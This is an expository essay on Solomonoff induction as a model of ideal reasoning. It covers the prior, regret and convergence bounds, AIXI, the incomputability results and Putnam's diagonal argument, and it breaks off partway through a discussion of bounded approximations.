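# Solomonoff induction as a model of ideal reasoning: the objections from incomputability and Cartesian dualism

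## What is Solomonoff induction, and in what sense is it called ideal?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. A predictor that follows it considers every computer program that could have produced the data observed so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines what the programs would print next into a forecast. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970.

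Solomonoff induction belongs to the Bayesian tradition. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any evidence comes in, and then uses Bayes's rule to revise those probabilities in light of the evidence. The rule does not determine which prior to start from. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, and that assumptions that work well in some circumstances fail in others. Solomonoff wanted a prior without these limitations. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he invented a single prior that a reasoner can substitute for each actual prior in Bayes's rule. If the substitution works, there is a definite answer to what anyone should expect given any data.

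### The prediction task

A source outputs zeros and ones, one at a time. Before each symbol appears, a predictor assigns probabilities to 0 and 1. A predictor here is any fixed rule that turns the symbols seen so far into such a forecast.

Solomonoff thought that almost all problems of induction, and perhaps all of them, can be stated as predicting the next item in a sequence, provided the sequence is long enough to hold all the relevant information. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made the claim for all of them in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003). Whether the next raven will be black is already a question about a sequence, and sorting objects into classes becomes one if the predictor sees a series of labelled objects and must forecast the next label. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that decisions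 depend only on what one expects to observe, so a good forecaster needs no separate account of which theory is true. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions a complication but sets it aside. The state of the stock market can be written as a string of bits in many ways, and the forecasts depend on which one the reasoner picks.

The usual score for comparing predictors is log loss. A predictor that gave probability $q$ to the symbol that then appeared loses $-\log_2 q$ bits. It loses one bit if $q = 1/2$, almost nothing if $q$ is close to 1, and an infinite amount if $q = 0$. Its total loss is the sum over all rounds. Its regret relative to another predictor is how much more it loses in total on the same data.

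### From programs to probabilities

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Nearly everyone in the field accepts the thesis that any procedure a person could carry out step by step can be carried out by some Turing machine. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. A universal machine is in effect a programming language, and the theorist chooses one, called the reference machine $U$, for measuring programs. A program is a string of bits on $U$'s input tape, and its length is the number of bits. The theory uses machines whose output tape only moves forward, so $U$ can add to what it has printed but never revise it.

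Now let a fair coin write the input tape. The chance that the coin produces one particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. The Solomonoff prior of a string $x$, written $M(x)$, is the chance that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk stands for any continuation, including none. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer produce $x$ if any bits were cut off the end. This avoids counting the same program again with extra bits added. Neth gives a simple example in Python, where printing zeros forever takes two short lines, while printing ten zeros followed by endless ones takes a counter and a second loop. If the reference machine resembles Python, the endless zeros therefore get more weight. A string also gains weight when many programs produce it, even if none of them is especially short.

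Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs by counting, rather than assuming it. They treat all $2^L$ bit strings of some large length $L$ as equally probable. A program of $k$ bits that prints $x$ still prints $x$ whatever $L-k$ bits follow it, so $2^{L-k}$ of the strings begin with that program. Its share of the total is $2^{L-k}/2^L = 2^{-k}$. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

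The Solomonoff predictor conditions this prior on the data. Its probability that symbol $a$ follows the string $x$ is

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

which amounts to discarding every program whose output has already departed from the data and comparing the weight of what is left.

The prior has another form, closer to ordinary statistics. Let a hypothesis $\nu$ be a rule that gives a probability $\nu(x)$ to every finite string, and let the hypothesis class be the set of all the hypotheses that the predictor takes into account. Then average them:

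$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis $\nu$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. These hypotheses may involve chance, whereas each program in the coin-flip formula is deterministic, yet $M$ and $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor. This is because some programs make $U$ keep reading the input and use the further bits, so ignorance about the program has the same effect in the sum as chance in the hypotheses. For example, a program that copies the rest of its input to its output behaves exactly like a fair coin if the input tape was written by flipping a fair coin.

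### A worked example

Nobody can write out the full sum, but three hypotheses are enough to show how it works. Suppose "all zeros" has weight 1/4, "alternating 0101…" has weight 1/4, and "fair coin" has weight 1/2, and the data turn out to be 0000.

Before any data, the probability of a 0 is $1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 \cdot 1/2 = 3/4$. After one 0, the coin's weight has halved and the other two weights are unchanged, so all three hypotheses have equal weight and the probability of a second 0 is $1/3 + 0 + 1/6 = 1/2$. The second 0 eliminates the alternating hypothesis. Each further 0 halves the coin's weight again and leaves the weight of "all zeros" unchanged.

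| Symbols so far | Forecast for another 0 | Log loss when a 0 arrives (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 00 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 000 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 0000 | 17/18 | 0.08 |

The mixture gives the string 0000 a total probability of $1/4 + 1/2 \cdot 1/16 = 9/32$. A fifth zero would lower this to $1/4 + 1/2 \cdot 1/32 = 17/64$, and dividing 17/64 by 9/32 gives the 17/18 in the last row. The total loss on the four zeros is $-\log_2(9/32)$, about 1.83 bits. A predictor that assigned probability 1 to "all zeros" from the start would have had no loss. The mixture's total loss stays below 2 bits however long the zeros continue.

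### Dominance and the regret bound

The ceiling of 2 bits is no accident of the numbers. A mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x$$

This property is dominance: the mixture always gives at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives. The regret bound follows in two steps, which Sterkenburg sets out. The forecasts that a predictor makes along a sequence multiply together to give its probability for the whole string, so its total log loss is just $-\log_2 \xi(x)$, and likewise for the hypothesis. The regret is then

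$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\nu(x)} \le -\log_2 w_\nu$$

For "all zeros", with weight 1/4, the bound is 2 bits. For the fair coin, with weight 1/2, it is 1 bit, and some sequences reach the bound. On 0110, for example, the coin loses 4 bits and the mixture loses 5. With Solomonoff's weights, $-\log_2 w_\nu$ equals $K(\nu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Not knowing in advance that $\nu$ would do best therefore adds at most $K(\nu)$ bits to the total loss, even over an endless sequence.

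The derivation uses no assumption about where the data come from. It holds for every sequence, including sequences that no program could generate, because it compares the mixture with a rival on the same data, however well or badly the rival does. Rathmanner and Hutter extend it to rivals that are themselves mixtures. Suppose a coin has a bias that no program can compute, so the true hypothesis is missing from the class. Laplace's simple rule, which forecasts from the observed frequency, still does well on that coin. Since a program can compute the rule, the Solomonoff predictor does as well up to a constant. In general, wherever some computable predictor succeeds, the Solomonoff predictor succeeds too. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach gave up on proving that induction will work and tried to show that it works if any method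 does.

### Convergence, and what it assumes

A stronger result needs a stronger premise. Assume that the data come from some computable probability distribution $\mu$: an algorithm exists that can calculate, to any accuracy, how probable each next symbol is. Then, with probability 1 according to $\mu$, the forecasts of the Solomonoff predictor converge to the true probabilities:

$$M(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) - \mu(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) \to 0$$

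Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected sum of the squared differences, over all time, stays below $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the expected squared differences must shrink to zero. For example, if a 100-bit program generates a deterministic sequence, the probabilities that the predictor assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most about 69 over all time. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, quote a version that counts mistakes. If a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes $E$ errors, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most $E$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{E}$.

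These theorems are remarkably general because they don't require observations to be independent or the source to keep the same character over time, as much of statistics does. But the convergence theorem does assume that the true source is in the hypothesis class, a condition called realizability or the "grain of truth" condition. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this assumption as very weak, since every known physical system seems to be computable. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an inductive assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate. The theorem also guarantees convergence only with probability 1, so there can be exceptional sequences on which the forecasts never settle.

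Neither theorem determines when the errors will occur. A source can follow a simple pattern for a million symbols and then change, and a high $K(\mu)$ already allows for that. But what the predictor has already seen can reduce later errors. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that repeats one complicated picture of about a million bits. The overall bound permits about a million errors, but once the picture has appeared once, the remaining error is small, because a program that already has the picture needs only an instruction to copy it. They also report behaviour that is strange for a model of good judgement. After a long run of ones, the probability of a zero depends on how simple the length of the run is, so the predictor assigns a zero a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of such probabilities over all time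 is finite, so this behaviour does not affect convergence.

### Semimeasures

The prior $M$ is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print a few symbols and then run for ever in silence. A program that prints 01 and nothing more adds to $M(01)$ but to neither $M(010)$ nor $M(011)$, so the values for the continuations can add up to less than the value of the string:

$$M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x)$$

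A function with this property is a semimeasure. The theory includes semimeasures in the hypothesis class because an algorithm can list all machines, but no algorithm can list exactly those that go on printing. The wider class is also convenient because its members are lower semicomputable and $M$ is one of them. A function is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approach its values from below, even without bounding the error.

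The missing probability is a problem for a theory of rational belief, since standard arguments purport to show that anyone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale at each step, multiplying the rescaled value of $x$ by $M(xa)/(M(x0)+M(x1))$ to get the rescaled value of $xa$. Alternatively, one can interpret the missing probability as the probability that the sequence ends after $x$. Sterkenburg thinks this interpretation is hard to reconcile with the claim that any problem fits the prediction task, because a reasoner who thinks the sequence might end could encode the ending in the sequence like anything else. He concludes that semimeasures are used mainly for mathematical reasons.

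### AIXI

Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action in 2000 with a theoretical agent called AIXI. At each step $t$ the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are environments, which are rules that give the probabilities of percepts in response to a series of actions, and it mixes them with Solomonoff-style weights. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards under this mixture, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Later rewards usually count for less, so that the total stays finite. Everything described so far also applies to AIXI, which must solve a planning problem as well.

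### What the advocates claim

Solomonoff's ambitions went beyond forecasting. In a 1997 memoir quoted on his website's *Biography and Pictures* page, he recalled wondering as a young man whether there was a general method for discovering all scientific truths. In the same memoir he called his theory a kind of "gold standard" for inductive systems, while conceding that no computer can calculate it. By 2009 he was making a stronger claim. A summary in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications* states that the theory's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

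Hutter uses stronger language in an abstract that appears in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), where he states that Solomonoff's theory "formally solves the problem of sequence prediction" when the prior is unknown. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that it solves the problem of inductive inference in much the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. They compare it to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms mathematicians can use to formulate all of mathematics.

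Rathmanner and Hutter defend the theory partly by arguing that it clears up old puzzles. In Laplace's treatment of repeated observations, a law such as "all ravens are black" starts with probability zero, because he spread his prior smoothly over every possible proportion of black ravens, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Solomonoff's prior gives simple laws a positive weight, and Rathmanner and Hutter show that its probability for the law goes to 1 if only black ravens turn up. This improves on Laplace, but any prior that gives the exact law some weight has the same effect, as their own discussion of Laplace makes clear.

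They also claim that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations, because the preference for short programs follows from treating all inputs alike. Sterkenburg is not persuaded. He cites a theorem that other random sources, such as a biased coin, yield the same family of priors as the fair coin, even though a program's probability then no longer depends on its length alone. The proofs of success also rest on dominance, and simplicity affects only the size of a constant in them. Sterkenburg seems right here, because the theorems would hold for any positive weights on the same hypotheses and so cannot show that short programs deserve the most weight.

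Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that, because of the constants in the bounds, the predictor may be optimal only in the long run, and a more specialised method may beat it on short sequences. They also acknowledge that its early forecasts depend on the choice of reference machine.

### Three senses of "ideal"

"Ideal" can mean a standard for judging reasoners, a target for them to approximate, or a simplified model for understanding reasoning. Rathmanner and Hutter use the similar term "gold standard" in all three senses within a couple of pages, and their illustrations show how different these senses are.

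An ideal that serves as a standard only has to give the right answers. For example, mathematicians have shown that Rubik's cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a person who takes 60 has used at least 40 more than necessary, whether or not they could have found the shorter route. Solomonoff's 1997 remark fits this sense of "ideal". So do the claims that the theory solves sequence prediction or induction, because they are about which forecasts are correct.

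An ideal can be a target for practical methods to approximate. In chess, searching every line of play to the end of the game would yield perfect moves. No machine can complete that search, so programmers cut it short and estimate the value of the positions where it stops. This worked well enough for the computer Deep Blue to defeat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Rathmanner and Hutter treat Solomonoff induction as a target when they call it a guide for practical approximations, as does Solomonoff when he denies in 2009 that incomputability hinders its use. Leike and Hutter treat AIXI the same way. They write that it can only serve as an ideal, and that an ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, meaning that some algorithm's estimates eventually settle on the right answer, or it would be useless as a guide to research. A target has to satisfy more than a standard does, because getting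 closer to it must bring some benefit.

In the remaining sense, Solomonoff induction is ideal as a model, or what Rathmanner and Hutter call "a conceptual tool in understanding induction". Physicists study frictionless planes to isolate the effect of gravity, and one might similarly study a reasoner without limits to isolate the effects of evidence and a prior. Sterkenburg discusses some machine learning researchers who use Solomonoff induction in this way to explain why neural networks that favour simple functions generalise well, but he doubts that it explains much. A model that is false in many respects can still be useful, as long as what it leaves out does not matter to the question being studied.

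A theory can be ideal in one of these senses and not in the others. For example, a chess coach may call a move a blunder because perfect play refutes it, but still advise the pupil not to search any deeper.

The objection from incomputability is that no computer, however fast or large, can calculate the Solomonoff prior or the forecasts that follow from it, so no reasoner could do what the theory prescribes. The objection from Cartesian dualism is that the theory places the predictor outside the world that produces its data, whereas every actual reasoner is a physical part of the world it tries to predict.

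## How far is it from computable, and could a computable method do as well?

To calculate $M(x)$ exactly, a reasoner would need to know every program whose output begins with $x$. Many programs are easy to classify because they soon print either all of $x$ or a wrong symbol. Others print the first few symbols of $x$ correctly and then print nothing for a long time. Such a program may be in the middle of a long calculation, or it may be stuck in a loop and never print again, and running it for longer may not reveal which. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Deciding whether a program will ever print its next symbol is just as hard, because a programmer can add to any program an instruction to print one more symbol when it halts.

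An algorithm can still approach $M(x)$ from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps, and so on, so that every program eventually gets enough running time. Whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$, the algorithm adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total. The total never falls, and its limit is $M(x)$. Leike and Hutter (2015) give this explanation of why $M$ is lower semicomputable in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

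The algorithm cannot supply a margin of error. Suppose the total stands at 0.30 and someone guarantees that the true value is below 0.31. Any program of six bits or fewer that printed $x$ would add at least 1/64, or about 0.016, so the guarantee would imply that no uncounted program of that length will ever print $x$. Anyone who could produce such guarantees at every level of accuracy could determine whether any given program will ever print $x$, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

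### Levels of incomputability

Some incomputable functions are further from computable than others. Logicians rank them with the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies a yes-or-no question by how many alternating uses of "there is" and "for every" it takes to state the question in terms that a machine can check. "Does this program halt?" means "Is there a number $k$ such that the program halts within $k$ steps?" A machine that tries each $k$ in turn will eventually confirm a yes, but it can never confirm a no. "Does this program print for ever?" means "For every $n$, is there a $k$ such that the program has printed $n$ symbols within $k$ steps?" This question is one level harder, and no search is guaranteed to settle it either way. To classify a numerical function such as $M$, logicians ask whether its value at $x$ exceeds a given fraction.

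One can also define limit computability using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. A function is limit computable if a machine with this oracle could compute it. An ordinary machine can still produce a series of estimates that settles on the right value. Leike and Hutter compare this to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment to take the current estimate. That estimate will be good if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. An ordinary machine cannot compute functions above this level even in this weak sense.

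The forecasts of the prior $M$ are further from computable than $M$ itself, which an algorithm can approach from below. A forecast is the ratio $M(xa)/M(x)$, and an estimate of this ratio can fall as well as rise as more programs are found. Suppose the running totals are 1/4 for $x$ and 1/8 for $xa$, so the forecast for $a$ is 1/2. If the search then finds a three-bit program that prints $x$ followed by the other symbol, the total for $x$ rises to 3/8 and the forecast drops to 1/3. If it next finds a three-bit program that prints $xa$, both totals rise by 1/8 and the forecast returns to 1/2. Leike and Hutter prove that the forecasts are limit computable and that no algorithm can approach them from below.

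Solomonoff's rescaled prior, which corrects for the missing probability, is also only limit computable, even before anyone divides to get a forecast. In a true probability distribution, the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so rising lower bounds on all but one of them give a falling upper bound on the remaining one. A true distribution that is lower semicomputable is therefore computable. The function $M$ can be lower semicomputable without being computable only because some of its probability is missing.

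The data in the prediction task never end, so one might leave out the programs that print a few symbols and then nothing. Leike and Hutter examine this variant too. Multiplying it by a constant turns it into a true probability distribution, but it is harder to compute, because counting a program now requires knowing that it prints for ever. Leike and Hutter prove that the variant is not limit computable, though only for a reference machine that they build for the purpose. They start from a set $A$ of numbers whose membership no limit-computable procedure can decide. For each number $n$, their machine has a short input that prints $n+1$ ones and a zero, and then goes on printing zeros for ever if and only if $n$ belongs to $A$. Everything else on the machine is symmetrical between ones and zeros. The variant therefore gives that string and its inverse different weights exactly when $n$ is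 in $A$, so estimates that converged to the weights would also provide a limit-computable way to decide which numbers are in $A$. The proof leaves open whether the variant is limit computable for a more natural reference machine.

### Where AIXI stands

AIXI inherits these difficulties, and Leike and Hutter identify two more in their paper on the agent. One is that AIXI must choose the action with the highest value, but two actions may have exactly the same value. Better estimates then only bring the two numbers closer together, and no finite amount of calculation is guaranteed to show that they are equal. Having to break ties moves the agent up one level in the hierarchy.

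The other difficulty comes from Hutter's original definition of value for an agent with no fixed lifetime, which counts rewards only in histories that continue for ever. This brings back the question of whether a program prints for ever, and so moves the agent another level away from computability. The definition can also make the agent choose oddly, by preferring a much smaller reward. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment produces no more percepts, while another earns 0.01, after which percepts continue for ever without further reward. An agent that knew this and followed the original definition would take the 0.01.

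Both difficulties can be fixed. The agent can accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and that margin can shrink towards zero over time. The theorist can redefine value to count every reward, whether or not the environment stops later. With both changes, AIXI is limit computable on every reference machine.

AIXI is not computable on any of them if it must choose the exact best action. To prove this, Leike and Hutter suppose that an algorithm for AIXI exists and use it to construct an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and the maximum reward at every step once the agent has deviated. In this environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the environment is computable, so AIXI gives it a positive weight, and the expected value of deviating never falls below that weight. Deviating therefore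 eventually has a higher expected value than the action AIXI takes, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

The stronger negative results hold only for particular reference machines. The abstract of the paper on AIXI includes the unqualified claim that the agent is not limit computable, but the supporting theorem is for the original definition of value on a specially built machine.

| Quantity | What is possible on every reference machine | What is impossible |
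|---|---|---|
| Prior $M$ | Estimates that only rise | Exact computation |
| Forecasts from $M$ | Estimates that settle eventually | Estimates that only rise |
| $M$ without the programs that stop printing | Estimates that settle, with the help of a halting oracle | Estimates that settle without one (special machines only) |
| Exact AIXI, original definition, no fixed lifetime | Choices that settle, with the help of a stronger oracle | Computation (every machine); choices that settle without an oracle (special machines only) |
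| Near-optimal AIXI, every reward counted | Choices that settle eventually | Computation (special machines only) |

### Putnam's diagonal argument

These results are about particular predictors, but in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already ruled out any computable rule that does as well. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who was working on an inductive logic, a formal definition of how strongly any evidence confirms any prediction. As Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap to be trying to design a "universal learning machine" and set out to prove that no such machine can exist.

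Putnam set two conditions. First, the machine must eventually detect every computable pattern. If the data follow such a pattern, the probability the machine gives to the correct next symbol must at some point rise above one half and stay there. Second, the machine must itself be computable. Putnam's own wording of the second condition was slightly weaker, requiring only that, for any computable pattern the data follow, one can calculate how many more symbols it will take to push that probability above one half.

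The proof that nothing satisfies both conditions is short. Take any computable predictor $p$ and build a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, calculate the forecast and choose the symbol that $p$ considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p(0 \mid x_1 \ldots x_t) \le 1/2 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sequence is computable because $p$ is. But $p$ never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it fails the first condition. It loses at least one bit on every symbol, whereas a predictor that contained the program for this sequence would lose nothing. The regret therefore grows without limit.

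Laplace's rule of succession is a good rule to try the construction on. After $t$ symbols, $n$ of them zeros, the rule gives another zero the probability $(n+1)/(t+2)$.

| Symbols so far | Laplace's probability for 0 | Next symbol | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
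| 01010 | 4/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

Laplace's rule fails on the sequence 0101…, which is about the simplest pattern after endless zeros. The rule loses about 7.1 bits on the first six symbols and about 103 bits on the first hundred, slightly worse than tossing a coin. More data will not help, because the rule counts symbols but ignores their order.

One could patch the rule by giving half the weight to Laplace's forecasts and half to the hypothesis that the data alternate 0101…. The patched predictor gives an initial 0 the probability 3/4, so the construction now starts with a 1. This eliminates the alternating hypothesis, and the sequence continues with a 0 and then 0101…. A further patch could handle 100101…, but another sequence would then defeat the new predictor. A program for the defeating sequence consists of the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions, so a simple predictor always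 fails on some sequence that is nearly as simple as the predictor.

Leike and Hutter use the same construction to prove that $M$ is incomputable. If $M$ were computable, its forecasts would be too, and one could compute the sequence that always goes against them. Each new symbol would at least halve the prior probability of the sequence so far, so after $t$ symbols that probability would be at most $2^{-t}$. But some program would print this sequence. If the program had 100 bits, it would contribute $2^{-100}$ to the prior probability of every initial stretch, which is more than $2^{-t}$ from the 101st symbol on, a contradiction. Neth credits a similar 1985 result in statistics to David Oakes and adds that Philip Dawid pointed out the connection with Putnam that same year.

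Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among the things observed, so Putnam's difficulties did not arise for them. Where order does matter, he was prepared to consider only laws of finite span, under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a pattern worth detecting was a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, but Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it, and that any adequate account of those methods must therefore allow for it. A computable predictor can learn all the laws of finite span, including 0101…, so Putnam's argument does not apply to Carnap's more modest aim. The two disagreed about how much a general theory of induction should cover, and Solomonoff agreed with Putnam.

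Putnam also believed that working scientists escape the argument. They consider hypotheses as people propose them, and accept the earliest proposal that fits all the data so far. If the true computable hypothesis is ever proposed, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg, drawing on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, thinks this comparison is unfair to Carnap. No algorithm can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, so either the proposals leave some out or they come from an uncomputable process. A Bayesian mixture over the same proposals would succeed in the same cases. The diagonal argument therefore applies to every method of prediction, including those of scientists if their way of inventing hypotheses is computable.

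### The attempt to escape through semimeasures

The Solomonoff predictor converges on every computable sequence, so it meets Putnam's first condition and must therefore violate the second. Levin's version of the theory has a way to soften the violation, which Sterkenburg explains by comparison with functions on whole numbers.

No algorithm can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input. Suppose one could, and call the functions on its list $f_1, f_2, f_3, \ldots$ Define $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$. This function is computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from each $f_i$ on input $i$, so it is missing from the list. An algorithm can list all the computable functions if we include those that give no answer for some inputs because their programs run for ever. It does this by listing all programs. The function $g$ is then on the list, at some place $k$, and this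 causes no contradiction because its program gives no answer for input $k$.

Likewise, a mixture that dominates every computable probability distribution cannot itself be computable. But the theory can admit semimeasures, which correspond to machines that may stop producing output. An algorithm can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a mixture of them is also a lower semicomputable semimeasure. So the mixture $M$ belongs to this class and dominates every member of it, which Putnam's argument rules out for computable distributions.

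In his 2018 paper, Sterkenburg considers what this might achieve if the members of the class are treated as rival prediction methods rather than hypotheses about the source of the data. $M$ would then be a method whose regret relative to any possible method stays below a constant on every sequence. Both of Putnam's conditions would hold in a weakened form, and there would be a universal learning machine after all.

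But a method of prediction has to produce forecasts, and the forecasts of $M$ are ratios. The ratio of two computable numbers is computable (as long as the divisor isn't zero), but the ratio of two lower semicomputable functions may not be lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg found a short proof that the forecasts of $M$ are not, and the proof is Putnam's original argument again.

No algorithm can approach the forecasts from below, because we could use it to build a computable sequence on which the predictor fails to converge. We would start with a run of ones and search for a length at which the forecast for another 1 exceeds one half. The search must succeed, because 111… is computable and the predictor converges on it. The result is also final, because an estimate that can only rise will stay above one half. We would then append a 0 and add ones until the search again finds a forecast above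 one half for another 1. This must happen because a block of ones followed by a 0 and endless ones is also computable. Repeating these steps forever gives a computable sequence, so the predictor should converge on it. But each 0 arrives just after the predictor has given more than half of the probability to a 1, which contradicts the convergence theorem. If the forecasts are merely limit computable, the construction fails at the search, because an estimate above one half may fall again and we never know when it is safe to append the 0.

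One could go further and count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. The forecasts of $M$ then qualify, but so do many new rivals, and Putnam's construction works again with a halting oracle. For any limit-computable predictor, there is a limit-computable sequence on which it never converges to correct predictions, and a rival at the same level that predicts the sequence perfectly. The same holds at every higher level of the hierarchy. Sterkenburg concludes that universality and computability are incompatible, however far one relaxes the notion of a computable method.

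### Is the theory the best compromise?

A defender could accept all this and still maintain that $M$ strikes the best balance between Putnam's two conditions. An algorithm can approximate $M$ from below, though it cannot compute it. $M$ also does as well, up to a constant, as any computable method, though it does not outperform every method at its own level. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally well call the theory unsatisfactory on both counts. If the conditions are requirements, nearly meeting them is not enough, and the right conclusion is that no universal method exists. He adds that the approximation is of little help to someone who needs a forecast today. That person has to stop the calculation at some point, and if the stopping rule is computable, then so is the resulting predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

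This answer is convincing about methods. No theorem ranks the possible compromises, so the claim that this one is best has no precise justification. But the argument also shows that incomputability is not a sign of poor design, because any rival that learned every computable pattern would also be incomputable. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka remarked in 1965 that an optimal strategy for induction, if there is one, cannot be computable. Someone who uses the theory only as a standard for judging forecasts can accept its incomputability, at least if a standard need not be something that a reasoner can carry out.

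### Is nature computable?

The defender may also drop the claim about rival methods and rely only on the convergence theorem. Sterkenburg points out that Levin's semimeasures are then unnecessary. Solomonoff's 1964 paper included a plain mixture over the computable distributions, which he knew was incomputable. This mixture also converges on every computable source, and its forecasts are proper probabilities. Its assumption that some computable distribution generates the data is also more natural than that of $M$, whose hypothesis class includes sources that may stop producing data.

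Rathmanner and Hutter consider this assumption very weak. They argue from the Church–Turing thesis (that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could) that the computable distributions include essentially any conceivable natural environment. In support, they cite John von Neumann's boast that if someone told him precisely what a machine cannot do, he could always build a machine to do just that. They concede that the boast is tongue in cheek and "not quite mathematically correct". It is false as stated, because no machine can decide for every program whether it halts, even though that task can be described precisely. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't support their conclusion either, because it concerns what people can work out by following rules and implies nothing about what physical processes do. Their argument also requires that nature itself be computable, a claim sometimes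 called the physical Church–Turing thesis.

The statistician Mark Schervish objected to this kind of assumption in 1985. He wrote that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg shares the doubt, and in the 2018 paper he adds that choosing any particular level of computability as the limit looks arbitrary.

A random source can still satisfy the assumption. Tossing a fair coin forever will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print, but the probabilities are one half each time, which is easy to compute. A counterexample would need a source whose probabilities no algorithm can calculate. One extreme case is a source that always produces the symbol to which $M$ gives the lower probability, so that the Solomonoff predictor would lose at least one bit per symbol forever. It is hard to see how observation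 could rule out such sources or establish that one exists, since every finite string of data is also the beginning of some computable sequence.

On that source, however, every computable predictor also does badly. By the regret bound, if $M$ loses at least $t$ bits on $t$ symbols, each computable rival must lose at least $t$ bits minus a constant, so in the long run none does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Schervish's objection therefore counts against the claim that the predictor will find the truth, but not against the claim that no computable method does better by more than a constant. Similarly, Sterkenburg grants that nature may be incomputable but finds it plausible that human methods of prediction are computable. But if they are, the Solomonoff predictor is not one of the methods available to humans, which is a problem for resting the theory on the second claim.

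## Do computable approximations keep what made it attractive?

Advocates of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection from incomputability by pointing to approximations. A programmer can write a predictor that limits how many hypotheses it considers and how long it runs each one, and can relax both limits as computers improve. Any such predictor is computable, so by Putnam's argument there is a computable pattern that it never learns. An approximation must therefore give up part of what made the theory attractive, and how much depends on the limits the programmer chooses.

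### Bounded versions and their costs

The simplest method is to set fixed limits. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of the prior that includes only programs of at most $L$ bits, stops each after $s$ steps, and ignores any output beyond $n$ symbols. As the limits grow, its value for a string $x$ rises to $M(x)$. The regret bound still holds within the limits, so if a 50-bit program prints the data in the time allowed, the total log loss is at most 50 bits. But if no program within the limits prints the data, the truncated prior gives the data probability zero, and its next forecast would require dividing zero by zero. The calculation is also very long, with some $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs to run even at $L = 100$, about a dozen characters of text.

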